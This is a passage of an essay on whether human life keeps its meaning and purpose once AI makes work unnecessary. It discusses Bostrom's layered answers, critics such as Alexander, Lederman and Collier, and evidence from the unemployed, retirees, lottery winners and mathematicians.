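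The first layer is pleasure. Bostrom thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture drug addicts, whereas mature technology could provide intense pleasure without the squalor. He told Greenberg that pleasure was intellectually uninteresting but "might ultimately be the most important single thing". Alexander says that, at worst, people who found nothing else to do would live in perfect bliss.

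The second is rich experience, which Bostrom calls experience texture. People would take pleasure in beauty, truth and goodness, much as some religions imagine the blessed contemplating God. Enhanced minds could appreciate art that nobody today could follow. If they live long enough, they may exhaust the profound truths within their reach, but Bostrom observes that people can keep enjoying more modest pleasures, such as a cup of tea, which may be as good on one's 200th birthday as it was a century earlier.

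Third, people could take up activities for their own sake, which would give them something to do as well as something to admire. To Summarise's *New Book Summary* lists games, art and relationships among the activities Bostrom has in mind.

The fourth layer is artificial purpose, a goal that people create to give themselves a reason to act. Like Suits, Bostrom uses golf as his example and treats the rules as part of the goal. People in utopia would have to define their goals to exclude many more shortcuts, and AI could design challenges to suit their enhanced abilities. Up to this point, Bostrom's utopia is roughly Danaher's virtual utopia with much more pleasure.

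Some people will feel that such purposes are fake, because nobody needs the ball to go into the hole. Bostrom adds a fifth layer for them: natural purposes, which come from tradition and other people's wishes. A community that wants to keep up its ancestors' rituals has to perform them itself, because sending robots would not count as keeping them up. Greenberg gave the example of a wedding speech, which might disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it was.

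Bostrom thinks there are many of these "quiet values", including honouring one's ancestors and giving one's life a beautiful shape. He says people hardly notice them now because urgent needs outshine them, as the sun outshines the stars by day. If nobody were hungry or in danger, it would make sense to care more about them. The idea is attractive but hard to check in advance. Some people who retire do discover interests that their jobs had crowded out, but others may find little to care about.

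### Climbing Everest for a friend

The fifth answer depends on whether one person can give another a real purpose. In Alexander's version of the case, A arranges to be sad unless B climbs Everest, if necessary by altering A's own brain. Sending a robot would not help, because A will cheer up only if B makes the climb. B cares about A, so B now has something to do that matters to somebody else. A also benefits from having given B a purpose.

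B's reason for climbing seems real. If B stays at home, A will suffer, and that suffering would be real even though A chose it. People often choose to create obligations, as when they make promises or have children.

Alexander nevertheless finds the scheme a little gimmicky, and there are good reasons to agree. Changing their brain back would end A's sadness sooner than any expedition, so A needs B only as long as A refuses to do that. The climb meets a real need, but A created that need to give B something to do, and the climb leaves A no happier than if A had never made the arrangement.

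The version Bostrom gave Greenberg involves wishes instead of sadness. One person wants another's wishes to come true, and the other wishes that the first would do a certain thing unaided. Erasing the wish would not make it come true, so that short cut does not work. Bostrom admitted that the case was "a bit hokey" but thought that subtler versions were common. The wedding speech is one of them, and it is more convincing because the couple want to hear from their friend out of care for him, not to keep him busy. A purpose like that seems as real as most purposes people have today.

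Bostrom's best answer to deep redundancy works only as long as people want things from each other. He accepts that if AI systems became better company, people would lose one of the ways they are useful to their friends. He also wonders whether the preference for human company is "generational", so that children who grow up with AI companions might not share it. If they don't, his answer could gradually stop working.

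### Meaning without making a difference

Bostrom tests these answers against the work of Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher of meaning in life. Hammerton summarises Metz's theory as saying that a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines do everything better, human effort no longer produces value, so people in a solved world would lack one of the main ingredients of a meaningful life, however happy they were. Danaher came to much the same conclusion from his own theory and called it the severance problem.

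The loss may not be total. If the friend's wedding speech is worth something because he wrote it, he has produced some value that no machine could have, and he partly meets Metz's condition. But this contribution is small compared with curing a disease.

Bostrom mainly replies by questioning whether people need to produce value at all. A virtuous person could be oriented towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and a solved world would offer more good things to love. He develops this idea into a theory he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Roughly, a person's life has meaning if it has a purpose that takes up much of that life and points beyond its everyday concerns. A nun who devotes herself to adoring God would qualify, whether or not she changes anything in the world. People could have such a purpose even if nothing required their effort, so on this theory deep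 redundancy does not rule out a meaningful life.

This resembles Hauskeller's view that people can find meaning as observers, and it faces the same difficulty. Suppose two people love justice equally, but one frees innocent prisoners while the other reads about that work with deep appreciation. Most people would probably say the first life has more meaning. If so, appreciation may be enough for some meaning, but making a difference adds more, and people in a solved world would mostly lack that extra meaning.

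Hammerton objects that Bostrom does not defend his theory systematically against its rivals. The objection matters less if Bostrom wants to show only that a solved world need not be meaningless, because for that he needs just one plausible theory that allows meaning there. To show that life there would in fact be meaningful, he would have to argue that his theory is better than Metz's, which he does not really do.

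Hammerton's other complaint is that Bostrom suggests pleasure and beauty might make up for lost meaning but never explains how to weigh these values against each other. Hammerton supposes that Bostrom would say he was not writing a technical work on value. A better answer is that exact weights matter only when the two sides are close. Bostrom told Greenberg that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want a solved world, and he later reminded Levy that meaning was only one of the values he had considered. Nobody needs a theory of value to prefer a world without childhood leukaemia, even if some doctors found their purpose in treating it. This argument is strong for people who are now ill or poor, but weaker for someone already healthy and comfortable whose main concern is having something worthwhile to do.

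### Sport, religion and danger

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and training regimen exactly how much they would lift in two years, the contest would come down to who missed the fewest sessions. If athletes had robot bodies, the one with the best body would win. Team games would hold up better, because gusts of wind would still make the result uncertain.

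These are real problems for competition, but they are less serious for people who play for the sake of playing. Nearly everyone who enters a marathon knows they will not win, and many could predict their time fairly well, but they run anyway. Perfect knowledge threatens the hope of turning out to be exceptional, which matters a good deal to some athletes but hardly at all to most amateurs.

Alexander has a similar worry about religion. Superintelligent minds might discover which religion is true, if any. If none is, worshippers would have nothing to worship, and if one is, going to church might become like doing one's taxes. He also asks how people with no unmet needs could pray, or how they could repent if they could edit out their sinfulness. Bostrom could reply that rituals also honour a family or a people, which is why some unbelievers keep them up. But believers who wanted faith would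 still have lost it, even if the customs survived.

Alexander's favorite suggestion, which Bostrom makes only in passing, is that there could be zones where utopia is suspended. A climber who fell into a crevasse there could not call a machine for rescue and might die. Alexander extends the idea to places where people give up their knowledge of genetics or God, and even to simulations in which someone lives as Napoleon with little or no memory of having been anyone else. He acknowledges that a dying climber may change her mind, and asks whether the law should let people enter without a safe word.

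Such zones would restore practical reasons for acting, because a climber in danger has to save herself. But she would be in danger only because she had chosen to be, much as golfers choose to use clubs. Tellingly, this most dramatic remedy for life in utopia also requires leaving it for a while.

### Would the problems ever run out?

Deep redundancy requires only that machines be better than people at solving whatever problems remain. A sceptic might object that each problem people have solved so far has revealed new ones, and this may well never stop, but machines could be better at solving the new problems too. Alexander imagines that the last scientific questions might need a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way and an AI with a brain the size of Jupiter. There would still be plenty to discover, but human help would not be needed.

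Davis also questions the premise, because people who could alter their desires at will would not stay recognisably human for long. She wonders whose world Bostrom is describing. He does say that life in a solved world would differ greatly from familiar human life and might require people to give up some of their values. But her point makes his question about purpose harder to answer, because people who missed having a purpose could remove the wish for one and then feel no loss. Anyone who thinks a purpose has value beyond the feeling of having one would have to say that these people were worse off without knowing it.

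Smith's political complaint is that Bostrom mostly neglects class, and he asks who the utopia is for. Levy similarly told Bostrom that rich countries with plenty to share already deny help to the poor. Bostrom answered "You might be right" and explained that in the book he assumes governance goes reasonably well and everybody gets a share. That is a fair way to isolate a philosophical question, but it means the book gives no reason to expect that most people will ever face that question.

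### Amodei's hunter-gatherers

The heads of two leading AI companies have offered a simpler reassurance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life would be meaningless without hunting, and that they would have been wrong. Sam Altman of OpenAI says that future jobs may look as "fake" to people today as today's jobs would to a subsistence farmer, but that the people doing them will find them important and satisfying. Lederman (2026), a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, quotes both remarks in his essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, but takes the fear that life will lose its meaning more seriously than Amodei and Altman do. He writes that for more than two years he has had fits of dread at the prospect of everyone losing their job.

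Lederman first considers discovery. Only one person can be first to reach the South Pole or prove a theorem, and machines may achieve all the remaining firsts. He decides that being first matters less than he once thought, and that a discovery matters for what it brings about. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still saved all those patients. The example counts against the importance of being first, but it does not show that a scientist loses nothing to automation. The alien never gave penicillin to anyone on Earth, so people still needed Fleming. They would not have needed him if a machine had already supplied the drug.

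That loss belongs with what Lederman calls service, work that meets other people's significant needs. He thinks service is good in itself and that its disappearance would be a real loss. The hunter-gatherer comparison fails here because people who gave up hunting took up farming and then other trades, and their neighbours needed the results. A society that had automated everything would have no needed work for its members to take up. Altman's satisfied workers would also lack service if their jobs met no real need, however important the jobs felt.

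Even so, Lederman does not think the loss would outweigh the gains. Much work is bad, and he gives the example of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who could not find a job that left him time for himself. Luo quit, cycled to Tibet and back, and in 2021 wrote a post praising "lying flat" that caught on among overworked young Chinese. Lederman also sees something narcissistic in regretting the end of other people's disease and need because it takes away one's own chance to be a hero.

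## What is known about people who do not need to work

Keynes judged the age of leisure by the rich people he knew, and Hauskeller disagreed but offered no data. Plenty of data on people without jobs is now available. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) bring together studies of the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and several other groups to see what they suggest about a future in which AI does most of the work. All four authors work at Google DeepMind, which is developing this kind of AI. They chose the studies by judgment rather than a fixed protocol, and favoured those that followed the same people for years or used events outside people's control, such as a factory closing.

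### Losing a job and leaving one

People who lose their jobs become less satisfied with their lives, and their mental health gets worse. Lost income explains only part of this, and the harm grows the longer they stay unemployed. Their daily mood suffers less. Some research finds that the employed and the unemployed feel about equally good over an average day, because many people do not much enjoy working and the unemployed can spend those hours on something more pleasant. In Keynes's terms, an unemployed person may live agreeably enough and still think that they are not living well. More pleasure, the first of Bostrom's answers to deep redundancy, would not obviously help them.

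In a Danish study of plant closures, workers who lost their jobs had a 79 per cent higher death rate that year, and still an 11 per cent higher rate twenty years later. They were also more likely to attempt suicide and to be hospitalised because of alcohol, traffic accidents or mental illness. Healthy and sick workers alike lose their jobs when a plant closes, so earlier illness is unlikely to explain the result. Denmark has a generous welfare state, so poverty probably explains less of it than it would elsewhere.

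Retirees have no job either, but most do well. Chan and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study that followed people into retirement found that life satisfaction barely changed for about 70 per cent, dipped and then recovered for 25 per cent, and steadily improved for 5 per cent. It found no group that became permanently less happy, although it included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring.

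The exceptions are the 20 to 30 per cent of retirees who feel that illness, dismissal or family duties forced them to retire. Their well-being falls much as it does in unemployment. People who chose to retire have higher well-being than those who did not, even after researchers allow for differences in health and income. Similarly, in one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job had lower well-being than mothers who worked only for the money and would rather have stayed at home.

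Retirement appears to cause some decline in memory and other mental abilities, and on average people lose a little of their sense of purpose. But people who leave poorly paid or physically hard jobs with little autonomy often feel more purpose afterwards. That fits Danaher's claim that work is structurally bad, at least for those workers, but it does not support his stronger claim that work is bad for most people.

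### Choice and stigma

Chan and colleagues conclude that how people fare without work depends largely on whether they chose not to work, whether they have found substitutes for what a job gave them, and what the people around them expect. The first factor seems to be a problem for both Danaher and Bostrom. If machines took every job, nobody would have chosen to leave, and most workers would be more like the employees of a closed plant than like happy retirees.

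Whether people chose to stop working may matter less than whether they are still expected to work. A German study followed unemployed people who reached retirement age and became pensioners. Their satisfaction with life rose significantly, although their incomes and daily routines hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent once people passed the age of early retirement, again without any significant rise in benefits or social activity. These people had not chosen to lose their jobs, but at that age nobody expected them to have one any more.

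British research also finds that unemployment hurts people less when their partner, the rest of their household or many others in their region are out of work too, even though high local unemployment makes it harder to find another job. All this fits Hauskeller's view that the stigma would disappear if everyone stopped working.

Scripter warned that the transition would be much harder, because the first people to lose their jobs would face the full stigma. The expectation that adults should work remains strong. In a recent American poll, 67 per cent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Stigma also cannot be the whole explanation, because people who lose a job lose more than respect.

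### What a job provides besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued in 1981 that people take jobs to earn a living but also get five latent, or unintended, benefits from them: a structure for their time, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in some collective purpose. She thought that losing these caused most of the distress of unemployment. The psychologist David Fryer replied that the lack of money did more harm, because people who are short of it cannot plan their lives or act freely.

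Creed and Macintyre compared the two theories among unemployed Australians. Financial strain predicted well-being best, as Fryer would expect. Status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, so it cannot show whether a lack of purpose made people unhappy or unhappy people saw less purpose in things.

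European studies find that the unemployed see their friends and family about as much as other people do, and sometimes more. This is surprising, since Freeman thought friendship was one reason people liked going to work. Those who drop out of clubs and outings seem to do so mainly because they cannot afford them. These findings help Danaher answer the worry that people without work would be isolated, though many of the unemployed mix mainly with others who have no job, perhaps to avoid being judged.

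Some of the latent benefits of work are easy to replace. Older people who volunteer tend to be healthier, more satisfied with life and have a stronger sense of purpose. These benefits appear at one hour of volunteering a week and grow little beyond two. Judging by these studies, Keynes's three hours of work a day may be several times more than people need, though people in their seventies who have had a career may need less than people in their twenties. Older people with hobbies also tend to have better mental health, which supports Danaher's claim that people can find much of what they need outside work.

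A hobby can be a game in Danaher's sense, but volunteering usually meets somebody's need, which makes it closer to what Lederman calls service. Its benefits are stronger when the volunteer feels appreciated. Machines could take over volunteer work just as they could take over jobs, and volunteers at a food bank that no longer needed them would be less likely to feel appreciated.

### Lottery winners and guaranteed jobs

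Lottery winners are closer to the people Keynes imagined, since they get money without having to earn it. In several American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 per cent of winners kept working. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or if they already had rewarding jobs. Most of those who wanted more freedom just cut their hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave.

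This may be weaker evidence against Keynes than it seems. He expected people with enough money to turn to other things, and $400,000 is not enough for most people to retire on at forty. In the American study, the winners who stayed in work had received $5.2 million on average, well below the average for all winners, so those who quit must have won much more. Lottery winners also still lose wages when they take time off, and most of their friends still work. Their choices show that people who can leave a decent job often prefer to keep it, but not how anyone would feel if there were no jobs.

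Cash trials provide even less evidence about people who do not need to work. The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked a little over an hour a week less than a comparison group and spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. The reduction in work was small, but $12,000 a year is too little to retire on. Chan and colleagues left such trials out of their review because most of the participants still needed to work.

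The Gulf states have tried something closer to artificial purpose. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. These jobs pay well and demand little, and public employees in Arab countries say in surveys that they are happier than private employees. This is at most weak evidence against Cordasco and Véliz's argument that people would get no self-esteem from roles that a government preserved artificially, because the surveys measured happiness rather than self-esteem. A secure, well-paid job with short hours would please most people even if they suspected that nobody needed them to do it.

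Depending on the state is also risky. After oil prices crashed in the 2010s, Gulf governments cut subsidies and often repressed protests. Danaher's basic income and Bostrom's well-governed utopia would both make people depend on what others decide to give them.

### Courtiers and society women

The idle rich who disappointed Keynes had no duties or ties, but Collier's essay in the magazine Asterisk, *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, looks at rich people who had many ties. At Versailles under Louis XIV, the duc de Saint-Simon had rank, leisure and some of the best theatre in Europe. He spent much of his life on disputes about precedence, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes. Collier finds similar preoccupations in the memoirs of Catherine the Great, a far more intelligent and open-minded observer. According to the historian Antoine Lilti, even the famous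 salons of the Enlightenment were devoted mostly to gossip.

These courtiers were busy all day, mostly with each other's standing, so if they failed, it was not for lack of things to do. This is a problem for Danaher's hope that security would weaken the desire for status. Saint-Simon was in no danger of going hungry, yet he cared about little besides status. But a courtier could win land and offices through the king's favour, real prizes that a game-like world would lack.

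In the 1980s the sociologist Susan Ostrander studied upper-class women in a Midwestern American city. Almost none of them had a job or expected to have one. They brought up children, entertained, and raised money on the boards of operas and hospitals. About a third disliked this voluntary work but felt they had to do it, and several doubted that it achieved much. One told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying". Most of the women seem to have enjoyed their lives, which Collier calls small but not bad. Keynes, by contrast, believed that women much like them were already having nervous breakdowns in his own time.

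She draws from them the more general conclusion that people do not need work to live meaningful lives, but they do need some way to earn respect, and a job lets them earn it by what they do. Without jobs, they fall back on family and group membership, and groups that confer dignity tend to police who belongs. She sees the same pattern among the working-class Italian Americans of Boston's West End in the 1950s, who cared little about their jobs and a great deal about their relatives and friends. Their lives were warm and close, but they bullied boys who did too well at school.

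Her argument is most relevant to the purposes that Bostrom hopes people will get from tradition and from each other. Collier's examples suggest that such purposes can fill a life. They also suggest a drawback that Bostrom's wedding speech does not make clear, which is that people who live by each other's expectations have to meet them.

Still, a few memoirs and ethnographies cannot show what leisure does to people in general. Court life grew out of centuries of feudal rank, as Collier acknowledges, and the West Enders were poor and had to work. *Post-Work* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that Matthew Yglesias came away with a more cheerful picture after a year of reading nineteenth-century novels, in which he found landed gentry who made civilised use of their time. But novelists may have chosen gentry who were interesting, just as the courtiers who wrote memoirs may have been the most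 obsessed.

### Which jobs machines can reach

Danaher's case for welcoming automation would be easier to accept if machines took the worst jobs first, which looked likely ten years ago. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compared 417 occupations using a survey that asked workers whether they were satisfied with their jobs and whether their work made the world better. Jobs that computers could take over more easily, according to estimates from 2013, were clearly less satisfying and meaningful. How easily computers could take over a job accounted for about 27 per cent of the differences between occupations in these ratings.

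They then repeated the analysis with estimates from 2023, which measured exposure to language models. The pattern almost vanished. More exposed jobs were very slightly more satisfying, but exposure accounted for only 1 per cent of the differences in satisfaction. Satisfying jobs therefore seem to be about as exposed to language models as other jobs, rather than less exposed as in the earlier analysis.

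The comparison is rough because the satisfaction survey dates from 2013 to 2015, and "exposed" in the newer estimates means that software could halve the time a task takes, not that it could replace the worker. Even so, the result fits Danaher's warning that automation would not be limited to unpleasant work. It also makes his first proposition harder to accept, because a teacher who loves teaching has more to lose from automation than a data-entry clerk.

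### Chess, Go and mathematics

Chess is still very popular, although computers have played it better than any human since the late 1990s. Danaher would predict this. Nobody needed the results of chess games, so stronger machines did not make the players less useful.

A machine that outplays everyone can take away a top player's hope of being the best in the world, a hope ordinary club players never had. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, explaining that even if he became the top player, there was something he could not defeat.

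Mathematics is a harder case, because mathematicians care about their results as well as the activity. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October 2026 (*Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, 2026). About 70 per cent said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. This figure measures career prospects, not how meaningful they find mathematics. Several respondents feared that universities would find AI cheaper than a postdoc, which would worry them even if they found mathematics as rewarding as ever.

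Other answers bear more directly on meaning. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of respondents felt less motivated to do research because of AI and 10 per cent felt more motivated. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.5 per cent would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on. That unhappiness could partly reflect career worries, since a young mathematician who is beaten to a result may lose a publication. The sample was informal, and almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released more than 700 further results on October 6.

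The written comments show more clearly what people thought they were losing. One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, then watched AI find a much shorter one, and now considers such proofs meaningless. This is a small example of Danaher's severance problem. Another was excited to see questions answered but missed the struggle of working on them. A third was fairly relaxed because advancing the field had never been their main aim, and wrote, "I just wanted to know". For that person, Hauskeller seems to be right that people can find meaning in what machines achieve.

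Some respondents already treat mathematics a little like a game by refusing to use AI. One doctoral student avoids it to learn how to solve problems, but complains that students who use it publish more and may look better to employers. A self-imposed obstacle works badly when others compete for the same jobs without it. Danaher could fairly answer that this is a problem with jobs, and that in his utopia nobody would need to publish.

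Many mathematicians are more hopeful. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports conversations with more than twenty of them, from prominent professors to incoming graduate students, and its author was surprised to find many optimistic. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, argues that mathematics is by definition a human practice. If so, people will have mathematics to do for as long as they want to understand it, whatever machines can prove. But the definition does not settle whether anyone will pay them to do it, or whether understanding a machine's proof would satisfy someone who had hoped to find the proof themselves.

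### Why this is not yet deep redundancy

All of these people have lost, at most, the need to earn a living, which is shallow redundancy, and many have lost less than that. Retirees still have to walk if they want to stay fit, and their grandchildren may need looking after. Ostrander's women could at least believe that the hospital needed their money. The evidence on shallow redundancy is fairly encouraging for people who have enough money and whose neighbours do not look down on them.

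That evidence is hard to extend to Bostrom's solved world. The stigma of not working would be gone, which should help. But volunteering, the best-supported substitute for a job, would mostly disappear too, because few tasks would need volunteers. Many people also see retirement as earned, and contented retirees may draw on decades of having been useful, but nobody has studied a population that was never useful and never expected to be.

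A survey could not settle the dispute over meaning either. If Danaher and Metz are right that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, high satisfaction among people in a solved world would not show that their lives had meaning. If meaning depends only on a person's own attitudes, surveys of purpose would be much better evidence, but only if the people surveyed had lived in such a world.

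Even the mathematicians have one practical reason to make an effort. One respondent wrote that the aim was to understand mathematics and that "AI can only assist me in this", which is true today but would not be in Bostrom's post-instrumental world.
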